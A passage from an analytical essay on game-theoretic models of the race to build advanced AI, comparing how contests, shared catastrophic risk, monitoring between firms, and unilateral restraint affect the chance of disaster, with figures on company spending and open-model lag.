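*Stratified Utopia* describes a division of this kind, in which nearby resources go to ordinary human purposes and distant galaxies go to more unusual ones. A reader raised the serious objection that many people would care about filling the distant galaxies with happy lives, so those galaxies would have many claimants. If A's rival also had linear values but wanted something different, winning would be worth 100 to both. Each would spend 25 under the lottery rule, and neither could give up part of the prize without losing something it valued.

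Any agreement also has to specify when the division becomes final. *Carving up the future* notes that Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493, when they had accounts of only one voyage. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes preventing a premature division of space resources and requiring governments to renew major treaties about them. Renewal would let the parties correct mistakes, but it would also give them a reason to build up strength before each renegotiation.

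A permanent division could itself cause a rush. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* criticizes a plan that would turn the wealth people hold before advanced AI into permanent rights over galaxies. Its main objection is to the lasting inequality. But if people knew that their wealth on a certain date would determine their share forever, they would also compete to have as much as possible on that date, as the Oklahoma settlers competed to be at the boundary at noon.

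## Models of AI development as a contest with shared risk

In most of the races considered so far, a party that stays out loses only the prize. A race to build advanced AI may differ, because a developer that hurries could release a system that nobody can control, and the disaster would also harm its rivals and bystanders. A *shared hazard* is a risk of disaster that one party's effort creates for every party.

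Suppose that drilling the seabed faster raises the chance of a blowout in which each of the two countries would lose 100. A country that adds one percentage point to that chance causes an expected loss of 1 to itself and 1 to its neighbour, but counts only its own. With ten countries around the same sea, it would count only a tenth of the damage. As in the usual contest, more effort also gives it a better chance of winning the prize. Models of AI development combine the shared risk and the prize in different ways, and their results differ on whether one party can make everyone safer by holding back.

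### Safety traded for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report published as a journal article in 2016, gives an early model. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c - s builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 - s, where s is the winner's safety level. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster and 1 - e if a rival wins safely, where e is *enmity*, or how much the team minds losing to a rival.

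Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower must choose a level below s - 0.2 to win, so its best payoff from winning is just under s - 0.2. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 - e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore raise s to 0.2/e before the follower prefers to undercut it. With complete enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With e = 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, and the chance is 60 percent.

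*Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. Surprisingly, so can more information about a team's own capability or its rivals'. Teams that know they are closely matched have a strong reason to skimp on safety. In the model, however, each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can slow down and see whether the others follow.

### More firms and a fixed pool of resources

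Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays arrival. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and makes disaster more likely if AGI arrives. If there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

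A much simpler example has the same pattern. Suppose equal firms compete for a prize of 100, and a disaster would cost every firm 100, including any that had left the race. A firm's chance of being first is its share of all spending on speed, and the chance that its AI is safe is the fraction of its resources it spends on safety. In equilibrium, each of n firms spends (n - 1)/(3n - 1) of its resources on speed, and this fraction is also the chance of disaster.

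| Firms | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff of each firm | Payoff of a firm that quits while the others carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 | -20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | -25 |
| 5 | 29% | -14 | -29 |
| 10 | 31% | -24 | -31 |

The critical number of firms here is three. With five firms, all would be better off if nobody built AGI, but a firm that quits alone does even worse than if it stays in the race, because it remains exposed to nearly all the danger and gives up its chance of the prize. Dziuda likewise told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

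This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation while investing billions in it. A rule that binds every firm reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety. Bueno de Mesquita notes that firms may therefore support regulation out of self-interest as well as concern for the public.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of disaster also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, each can expect to gain from AGI if it goes well, and may use additional resources to make it safer. UChicago Harris reports that limits on computing power can therefore backfire in a market with few competitors.

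### How far two firms push the technology

These firms divide their resources, but they cannot watch a rival and stop when it stops. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow this in *Racing to Ruin*, where two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed until each decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm and lasts only while at least one firm is still developing. After both stop, they keep earning profits from what they have built.

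A disaster would wipe out all future profits. If the hazard is 0.2 per unit of time, continuing development reduces a firm's expected future profits at a rate of 20 percent. Continuing is worthwhile only if better technology raises those profits at least as fast.

In one of their examples, each firm's profit is a prize that grows with its own technology, multiplied by its share under the difference form. Let b be the growth rate of the prize, and let k measure rivalry, or how strongly a lead in technology raises the share. A small advance raises a firm's share p at a proportional rate of k(1 - p), which is k/2 when the firms are level. The hazard starts at h and grows at rate g. A firm whose rival has just stopped at the same level will also stop once

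b + k/2 = h · exp(g · t)

Solving for t gives the latest time at which they stop, which is also the highest level of technology they reach:

t = (1/g) · ln((b + k/2) / h)

This is a ceiling on how far the firms go if each immediately sees when the other stops. A firm that stops at the ceiling knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If it stopped earlier, its rival would carry on alone. Fudenberg and Koh also derive a floor, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started.

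With b = 0.3, h = 0.2 and g = 0.4, the results depend on rivalry as follows:

| Rivalry (k) | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster before the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 58% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 78% |

Without rivalry, the ceiling is ln(1.5)/0.4, or about 1.0. At k = 1 it is ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.5. The technology is equally dangerous and the prize grows equally fast in both cases, but rivalry more than triples the ceiling because each firm also wants a larger share.

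If the two firms could agree to stop at the same moment, neither would lose any share to the other. Only the growth of the prize would matter, so they would stop at 1.0 however strong their rivalry was.

A more dangerous technology makes the firms stop sooner. With k = 1, if the initial hazard doubles to 0.4, the ceiling falls from 3.5 to 1.7, and the total chance of disaster by the time the firms reach it falls from 78 to 63 percent. Fear of a shared disaster restrains these firms because each can end the danger by stopping when its rival is ready to stop too.

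### Seeing a rival stop, and trusting it to

There may be a delay before each firm learns that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops first then falls behind for a while and remains exposed to the danger its rival creates. If the average delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and there is an equilibrium in which both race until a disaster occurs.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with firms that are already past the point at which both would prefer to stop together. The hazard is 1, so disaster would come after one unit of time on average, and the discount rate is 0.1. In multiples of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever about 1.2, and stopping alone beside a rival that never stops about 0.7. Endless racing is an equilibrium only if the average delay before a firm notices that its rival has stopped exceeds 15 units of time. The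 threshold is this high because racing almost certainly ends in disaster, so stopping is worthwhile even if there is only a small chance that the rival notices in time.

If detection is fast enough, every equilibrium ends in finite time, and the firms overshoot the ceiling by an amount roughly proportional to the average detection delay.

The firms also need some trust in each other to stop. Suppose each thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. With an average detection delay of 2 units, the outcome depends on the probability that the rival is instead rational. Below about 9 percent, both firms race until disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may either stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 17 percent, a firm is willing to stop first.

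Better monitoring can at first make it harder for rival firms to stop, and makes it easier only once detection is fast enough. Firms that give their rival an 8 percent chance of being rational can agree to stop at the same time if the average delay in detecting whether the other has stopped is more than about 2.3 units, because a firm that secretly continued would take a long time to find out whether its rival had kept the agreement. With shorter delays, the agreement fails because each firm is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first and relying on the other to follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units.

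These thresholds are low because the assumed danger is extreme. If the danger were smaller, firms would gain less from stopping and would need more trust to do so.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of a race comes from the contest and how much from the shared hazard. Gan's model covers a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose a constant fraction of their computing power for research that makes AI more capable. They use another 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

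The hazard of a disaster rises with the AI's capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety research accumulates. A disaster at any lab destroys the future income of all three labs. If no disaster occurs, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and their chances of winning depend on their arrival dates through the difference form. Gan sets k at 0.075 per month, so a lab that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's chance of winning.

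When each lab chooses for itself, it puts half of its computing power into capability research. The takeoff then lasts 18 months, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. The common rule that would maximize the labs' combined payoff limits this research to 0.06 percent of computing power, which lengthens the takeoff to 69 months and cuts the chance of disaster to 6 percent. This fraction is enough to finish in under six years because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If the rule must not delay arrival by more than a year, the chance of disaster falls only to 47 percent.

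The labs go so fast because each gains from arriving early but counts only a third of the hazard its haste adds, since the other two labs bear the rest. By arriving a month earlier, a lab gains 0.25 percent from receiving its income sooner and about 2.5 percent from a better chance of the prize. It therefore slows down only if a month's delay by the whole industry would reduce the hazard by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, no lab gains on another and the labs count the whole hazard, so a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough to justify the delay.

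Gan then removes the two forces one at a time:

| What drives the labs | Hazard reduction needed for a month's delay | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, with each lab counting a third of the hazard it adds | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest, with each lab counting all of the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| No contest, with each lab counting a third of the hazard it adds | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
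| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The common rule lowers the chance of disaster by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the reduction. If the labs already count the whole hazard, removing the contest lowers the chance only from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of the reduction. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard acts as if every gain from speed, including its gain in the contest, were three times as large. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65 percent of the reduction to the contest. This is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could show that it is the right one.

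The split also depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the reduction when removed first and 20 percent when removed second. The average is 44 percent, so the shared hazard accounts for more than half.

### Where Gan's numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgments rather than measurements. Gan also assumes that racing labs use half of their computing power for capability research, and chooses k to match. He attributes to the contest any part of that speed that impatience and the shared hazard cannot explain. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, but it is not independent evidence that the contest is that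 strong.

This procedure fails for some plausible inputs. If the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or the risk is below about 12 percent, no value of k makes the labs choose 50 percent. Some of the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period, which run from 9 to 18 months, are below the first limit. The 5 to 10 percent risks typical in surveys of AI researchers are below the second, although those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, which would probably raise them. With a short takeoff and k held at its original value, the labs race even faster, so a failure to fit the assumed speed does not mean that they would stop racing.

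The value of slowing down depends more on another of the model's assumptions, that safety knowledge accumulates month by month even when capability research has almost stopped. If extra time produced no such knowledge, delay would only prolong everyone's exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. Anyone who thinks safety researchers need more capable models to study should therefore expect less benefit from the 69 months than Gan calculates.

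The common rule also serves only the labs' interests, not those of customers who would have to wait for better AI or of anyone else a disaster would harm.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

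Gan concludes that the audits would not slow the race in his model, since each lab would gain as much from speed as before. They could still reduce the risk by making labs devote more computing power to safety. If every lab raised the safety share of its computing power from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of disaster would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The drop would be larger if the labs did not respond to feeling safer by racing faster, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, the chance would be 4 percent.

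Turning the accord into law would not change this result unless the law also limited speed. But the model does not include audits directly, so it cannot show how well they would detect a dangerous system or prevent its release.

### A disaster that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion than Fudenberg and Koh. Two countries are close to deploying AGI, and whoever deploys first takes the whole benefit. Suppose that deployment costs 10, the AI is safe with probability one half, and a disaster would cost each country 100. If safe AI is worth 60, the country that deploys expects

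0.5 · 60 - 0.5 · 100 - 10 = -30

The other country gets none of the benefit but faces the same risk, so its expected payoff is -50. Each would therefore rather deploy first at a loss than let its rival do so.

If a disaster would instead cause each country a loss of 1,000, the payoffs are -480 and -500. The advantage of going first is still 20, because both payoffs include the same expected loss from disaster. In this example, a country prefers to deploy before its rival whenever safe AI is worth more than 20. It expects to gain from deployment only when safe AI is worth more than 120, and the two countries together expect to gain only when it is worth more than 220. Tan calls the range from 20 to 120 the "suicide region". A larger loss from disaster widens this range by raising its upper limit.

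A country's confidence in its own safety work makes this worse. Suppose it thinks its own AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent. Letting the rival deploy first then adds 10 to the damage it expects, so it will deploy first even if the AI has no economic value. This incentive grows with the size of the disaster, so the country that worries most about AI may race hardest. Tan calls this a "saviour premium".

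The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one country waits, its rival deploys immediately, with the same chance of disaster. The country that waits therefore gets -50. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is better than either payoff. Tan defends the assumption for a race already under way, in which each side takes its rival's acceleration for granted. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms respond to danger because a firm that stops can lead its rival to stop, which a country in Tan's model cannot do.

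Tan considers two remedies. One is a deposit that a developer must post before deployment and forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. In the example, a penalty of 200 for unsafe AI would raise the threshold for deployment to 220, the level at which the two countries together gain. This penalty equals the damage to both countries. No developer could post a deposit that large for a global disaster, so Tan recommends smaller deposits as partial deterrents. The other remedy is to share the prize. If the country that comes second were sure of about 45 percent of the benefit, the threshold would also be 220. The countries would have to agree on this before either won, and then keep the agreement.

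### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a race to AGI does not have these payoffs. They start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume and revise them twice, using numbers only to rank the outcomes by preference.

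| Payoffs to one country | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see them | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the risks of a race counted in full | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With doubts about how much the winner gains | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision reflects several dangers that would also harm the winner. These include loss of control of the AI, misuse, a war to stop a rival from finishing, and less stable nuclear deterrence. For example, if AI could find hidden nuclear submarines, one side might be tempted to strike first. A technical way to keep AI under control would not remove the other dangers. A race would also leave less time for safety research at each level of capability.

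The second revision is that the winner may not be able to dominate everyone else. A small lead may not be enough, and a large one is hard to keep when rivals can steal the model, copy its behaviour or sabotage data centres. If AI improves itself very quickly, the lead may grow, but the risk that no country controls the result grows too.

With the final payoffs, a country no longer gains or loses by racing against a rival that holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. The revised payoffs alone are therefore not enough to conclude that it should hold back. Building on this, the usual reply to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is that if the other side will race anyway, most of the danger is already there, and staying behind only adds the risk of domination.

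They answer that no rival is certain to race, and that a country can affect what its rival does, since racing may convince the rival that it must race too. They wrote that in 2025 the world was not yet in a race to AGI, citing low government investment, the movement of researchers between countries and the release of many leading models. If they are right, treating a race as inevitable could help to start one. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

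*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, makes the disagreement more precise. Let W be the value of winning, D the damage from a disaster and q the chance that whoever wins loses control of its AI. If the rival pauses, a country that builds alone expects (1 - q)W - qD, while it gets 0 if it also pauses. Pausing is better if

q > W / (W + D)

If one side pauses, the other prefers to pause too only when the risk of disaster exceeds a threshold. This threshold is 50 percent if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if it is nine times as bad. Above it, each side still prefers to race if the other races, which makes the game a *stag hunt*. For example, suppose the value of winning is W = 10, the harm from a disaster is D = 90, the risk of disaster is q = 20 percent, and the side that is dominated loses 10. A country then gets 0 if both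 pause, -10 if it builds alone, -18 if both race and -26 if only its rival builds. Both sides want to keep an agreement to pause, but each needs assurance that the other is keeping it.

A commenter on the essay objected that W could equal or exceed D. Someone who hopes that AI will let them shape the far future, or live much longer, may accept a high risk to win. Leaders may also estimate q very differently, and those who think the danger is small will see a prisoner's dilemma where their rivals see a stag hunt.

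Models of competition between countries fit this picture. A 2025 report from the American research organisation RAND suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. According to Tan, its model also allows stable cooperation if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes make the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential and other systemic risks that accumulate over time.

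### Mergers, openness and one-sided restraint

The models broadly imply that fewer competitors would mean a slower and safer race. Gan finds a 53 percent chance of disaster with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. These figures assume that an extra lab does not add to the industry's total hazard at a given pace. If each lab instead adds its own hazard, labs may slow down as more enter, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation can help, but only in some environments. Gan's model has no prices, so it can't be used to compare the lower risk with what customers would lose from a merger.

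The effects of openness depend on what the parties reveal and when. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, knowing how capable everyone is increases the danger, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms need to know whether their rival has stopped. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from AGI. Near the end, monitoring could intensify the race, because a country that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system first.

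Gan calculates that if every lab immediately shared all its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard its research added. The labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave out some findings, which restores part of the advantage of private research. Their publications also reach foreign rivals, which the model omits.

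The models disagree most about restraint by a single developer. UChicago Harris reports that a firm that credibly commits to a slower and safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too, and that all of them can end up better off. The same model supports a public AGI project that puts safety first. Gan is less hopeful, because if one of his three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power, the others reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of disaster falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction if the same limit bound all three labs.

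Fudenberg and Koh's contest gives a larger effect. At k = 1, two firms that race to the ceiling face a 78 percent chance of disaster. If one stops at the very beginning, the other continues only to 1.9, and the chance falls to 44 percent. That drop is about 60 percent of what they would gain by stopping together at the best time. The remaining firm stops earlier because it already has 87 percent of the market and can gain little more from its rival. In Gan's model, the two remaining labs still compete with each other.

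## Leaders and followers in the AI race

The effect of one developer's restraint depends partly on whether that developer is ahead or behind. Contest theory gives conflicting predictions for unequal developers. Under the paradox of power, a poorer developer spends a larger fraction of its resources than a richer one. Under the discouragement effect, a developer that has fallen far behind cuts its effort or quits. If the prize is very large compared with what anyone has, all developers spend as much as they can.

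A company can have less money than its rivals without being behind them in the AI race. Meta (2026) reported revenue of 64.6 billion dollars for the third quarter of 2026, when it also launched what its chief executive called its first frontier model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter at 16.8 billion dollars, although Anthropic had some of the most capable models on the market. The paradox of power implies that Anthropic would spend heavily because it has less money, while the discouragement effect implies that Meta would spend lightly because it reached the frontier later.

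### A follower that always races

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) returns to the race between two firms but lets a firm that has stopped start again. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety research and institutions advance at a constant speed g, below 1. A disaster, which ends both firms' profits, can happen only while the more capable firm's technology is ahead of the level of safety research and institutions. A firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own progress and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

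The firms can race at full speed or *pace*, advancing only as fast as safety does. If both pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 - g)(α - β). If one paces while its rival races, it gives up more, (1 - g)α, because its rival's progress still hurts it. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these losses are 0.5 and 1. Suppose the hazard is constant whenever the technology is ahead of safety. If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 1, a leader would slow down at least briefly even if its rival never did, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium of this simple kind.

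In one of their examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader starts level with safety, slightly ahead of its rival. If the leader's initial profit is 100 per unit of time, its choices have these present values:

| What the leader does | What the follower does | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races forever | Races forever | 34.5 |
| Paces | Races until it catches up, then paces | 37.0 |
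| Paces until the follower catches up, then races | Races forever | 34.0 |

The leader gains by slowing down only if it expects the follower to join it later. The follower always races. Each step raises the follower's profit and, while it is behind, adds nothing to the danger, which depends only on the leader's technology. If the follower slowed down, it would also make the leader less willing to wait.

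A leader with a large advantage does not wait either, because keeping the lead is worth more to it than avoiding the danger. With these numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader paces only if its profit is less than about 2.4 times the follower's.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Companies develop models internally before they release them, and a firm can use that delay to build a lead before its rival responds. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing remains possible with a delay of up to about 0.6 units of time, long enough for a racing firm's own progress to more than triple its profit. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about 0.09 units, long enough for that progress to raise profit by only 19 percent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by admitting *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who follow their internal research.

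Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing in September 2026, and the heads of several rival labs supported him. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' interests with a public benefit. A firm that counts losses to society should pace more readily than the profit-maximizing firms in the model. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally and wants any other limits to apply to the whole industry. A leader that expected its rivals to keep racing would behave this way.

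Development costs nothing in the model, so a follower would save nothing by giving up and cannot be discouraged from racing. The result that followers always race is therefore weak evidence about how much of its budget a real follower would spend.

### Racing or a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, that compete to build artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost all economically relevant thinking. Each chooses once between racing and a moratorium. Racing makes a country faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 - W, and both countries lose C if the winner loses control. The chances of winning follow the difference form, where σ = 1/k measures uncertainty about the technology.

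Let s be the chance that a racing winner stays in control, here 0.85, and let B be (1 - s)/σ, the strategic value of the extra speed. Let q be the frontrunner's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice. The frontrunner will pause even if the laggard races when

C ≥ (s · W / (1 - s)) · (exp(B) - 1) · q - 1

The laggard will pause if the frontrunner does when

C ≥ (W / (1 - s)) · (1 - exp(-B)) · (1 - q) - 1

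Suppose that the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ = 0.1. If the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, it pauses once C exceeds about 1.4. The laggard pauses only once C exceeds about 3.6. Between these values, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call *subversion*.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Countries equally capable | Frontrunner 88 percent likely to win |
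|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both race or both pause | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

The laggard keeps racing longer because it gains more from racing. If the frontrunner pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. If the laggard races, pausing lowers the frontrunner's chance from 88 to 62 percent, but it also cuts the risk of disaster from 15 to about 6 percent, because disaster can then happen only if the laggard wins.

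A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, equally capable countries can sustain a pause when C exceeds 0.8 rather than 1.6. Greater uncertainty about the technology has a similar effect, because extra speed then adds less to a country's chances of winning.

A large lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause in Roussel and colleagues' model, because it will probably win anyway, but less willing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because it earns more every day that it stays ahead. A government that cares mainly about who builds superintelligence first may behave more like the frontrunner in Roussel and colleagues' model, and a company that depends on sales may behave more like the one in Fudenberg and Koh's.

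The moratorium in Roussel and colleagues' model also differs from a ban, because if both countries pause, one of them still wins, without any risk. A moratorium that ended before the safety problem was solved would be worth less than the model assumes.

Governments act on what they believe C to be, so Roussel and colleagues collect signs that the perceived danger is growing, including open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. These signs are consistent with a higher C. But most of the pauses in the table require a government to consider losing control several times as bad as winning is good, and the signs do not show that any government does.

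### What the companies spend

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than 210 billion dollars on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Most of the money goes to data centres and the computers inside them. The table compares capital spending with revenue, in billions of dollars. For Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, it uses revenue from a year earlier. Their revenue has probably grown since, so capital spending should be a smaller percentage of it than the table shows.

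| Company and period | Revenue | Spending | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, third quarter of 2026 | 64.6 | 34.9 | 54% |
| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | About 102 a year earlier | 51.4 | At most about 50% |
| Amazon, third quarter of 2026 | About 180 a year earlier | 78.7 | At most about 44% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 55% |

The Anthropic figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the data on Meta's spending come from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

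Meta's spending figure is what it paid for equipment and buildings that will last for years, while Anthropic's is an expense for the period, so their apparently similar shares of revenue are not directly comparable. Google expects its servers to last six years and its data centres between seven and forty. With those lifetimes, and assuming a typical data centre lasts twenty years, a year's use of new equipment and buildings costs about an eighth of the purchase price. Measured by annual cost, Anthropic probably spends a much larger fraction of its revenue than Meta does, as the paradox of power predicts.

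Promises of future spending differ even more relative to revenue. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about 800 billion dollars, or 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Google's purchase commitments, leases and similar obligations come to 1,076 billion dollars, less than three years of Alphabet's revenue even at the previous year's rate. But Anthropic's revenue may grow much faster, and Google's commitments cover more than AI.

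Meta provides some evidence against discouragement. It was not among the leaders, yet its capital spending rose by 80 percent in a year. Amazon also trails with its own models and has more than doubled its spending, but it earns money by renting computers to other developers, including Anthropic, so its data centres would be useful even if it stopped building models.

The big companies show signs of nearing the limits of their income. Ehsan (2026) writes in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that the five largest can no longer cover their spending with cash from their operations. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google and Meta had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning that their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations. Over the previous twelve months, however, the four companies he follows still had 62 billion dollars of free cash flow, 70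 percent less than a year earlier.

A company can spend more than its income for some time by borrowing or selling shares. Amazon's chief executive told investors, "We can fund this plan." Supply also limits spending. Microsoft cut its spending forecast by 5 billion dollars because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Judged by its spending, a firm that cannot get the computers it wants looks much like one that has decided to spend no more.

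### The United States and China

In the third quarter of 2025, the four American companies were spending at an annual rate of about 1.5 percent of American GDP. They plan to spend 720 to 740 billion dollars in 2026, or about 2.3 percent. Analysts at Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that China would invest 600 to 700 billion yuan in AI that year, including government money. That would be at most 0.5 percent of China's 2025 GDP, which its National Bureau of Statistics put at about 140 trillion yuan.

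Roussel and colleagues mention that the Chinese company Alibaba announced more than 53 billion dollars of investment along with its plans for superintelligence. Amazon spent that much in under nine weeks in the third quarter of 2026.

On these figures, the follower spends a smaller share of its economy than the leader, the opposite of what the paradox of power predicts. But as with military budgets, the choice of price measure determines which country counts as poorer. The figures also differ in coverage, because American companies build data centres abroad and sell to customers worldwide.

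American export controls may also explain low Chinese spending, because they prevent Chinese companies from buying many of the best chips. If so, those companies would buy every chip they could find, whereas a discouraged country would leave some unsold.

### Three months or ten

Chinese developers are not far behind on most measures, even though they spend so much less. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looks at *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Most of the best ones come from Chinese companies. For each open-weight model, he counts the days since a public proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index.

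| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo (2026) | Amazon | 175 |

The lag grows by a day for every day without a better open model. By 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind, although Amazon has far more money than Moonshot.

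Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag of more than half a year in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune models to public benchmarks, so the private ones may be a better guide to how far behind the followers are.

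These gaps may understate the leaders' advantage. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a leader with an unreleased model can already use it for its own research. But the lags in his table don't grow steadily from 2024 to 2026, which one would expect them to do if followers were giving up. Mozilla finds that the length of the tasks open models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones.

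These comparisons always use the best remaining follower. If a developer gave up, it would publish no new models and drop out of the data, but the lag would look the same as long as another follower kept up. A steady lag is therefore evidence that some followers are still racing, but not that all of them are.

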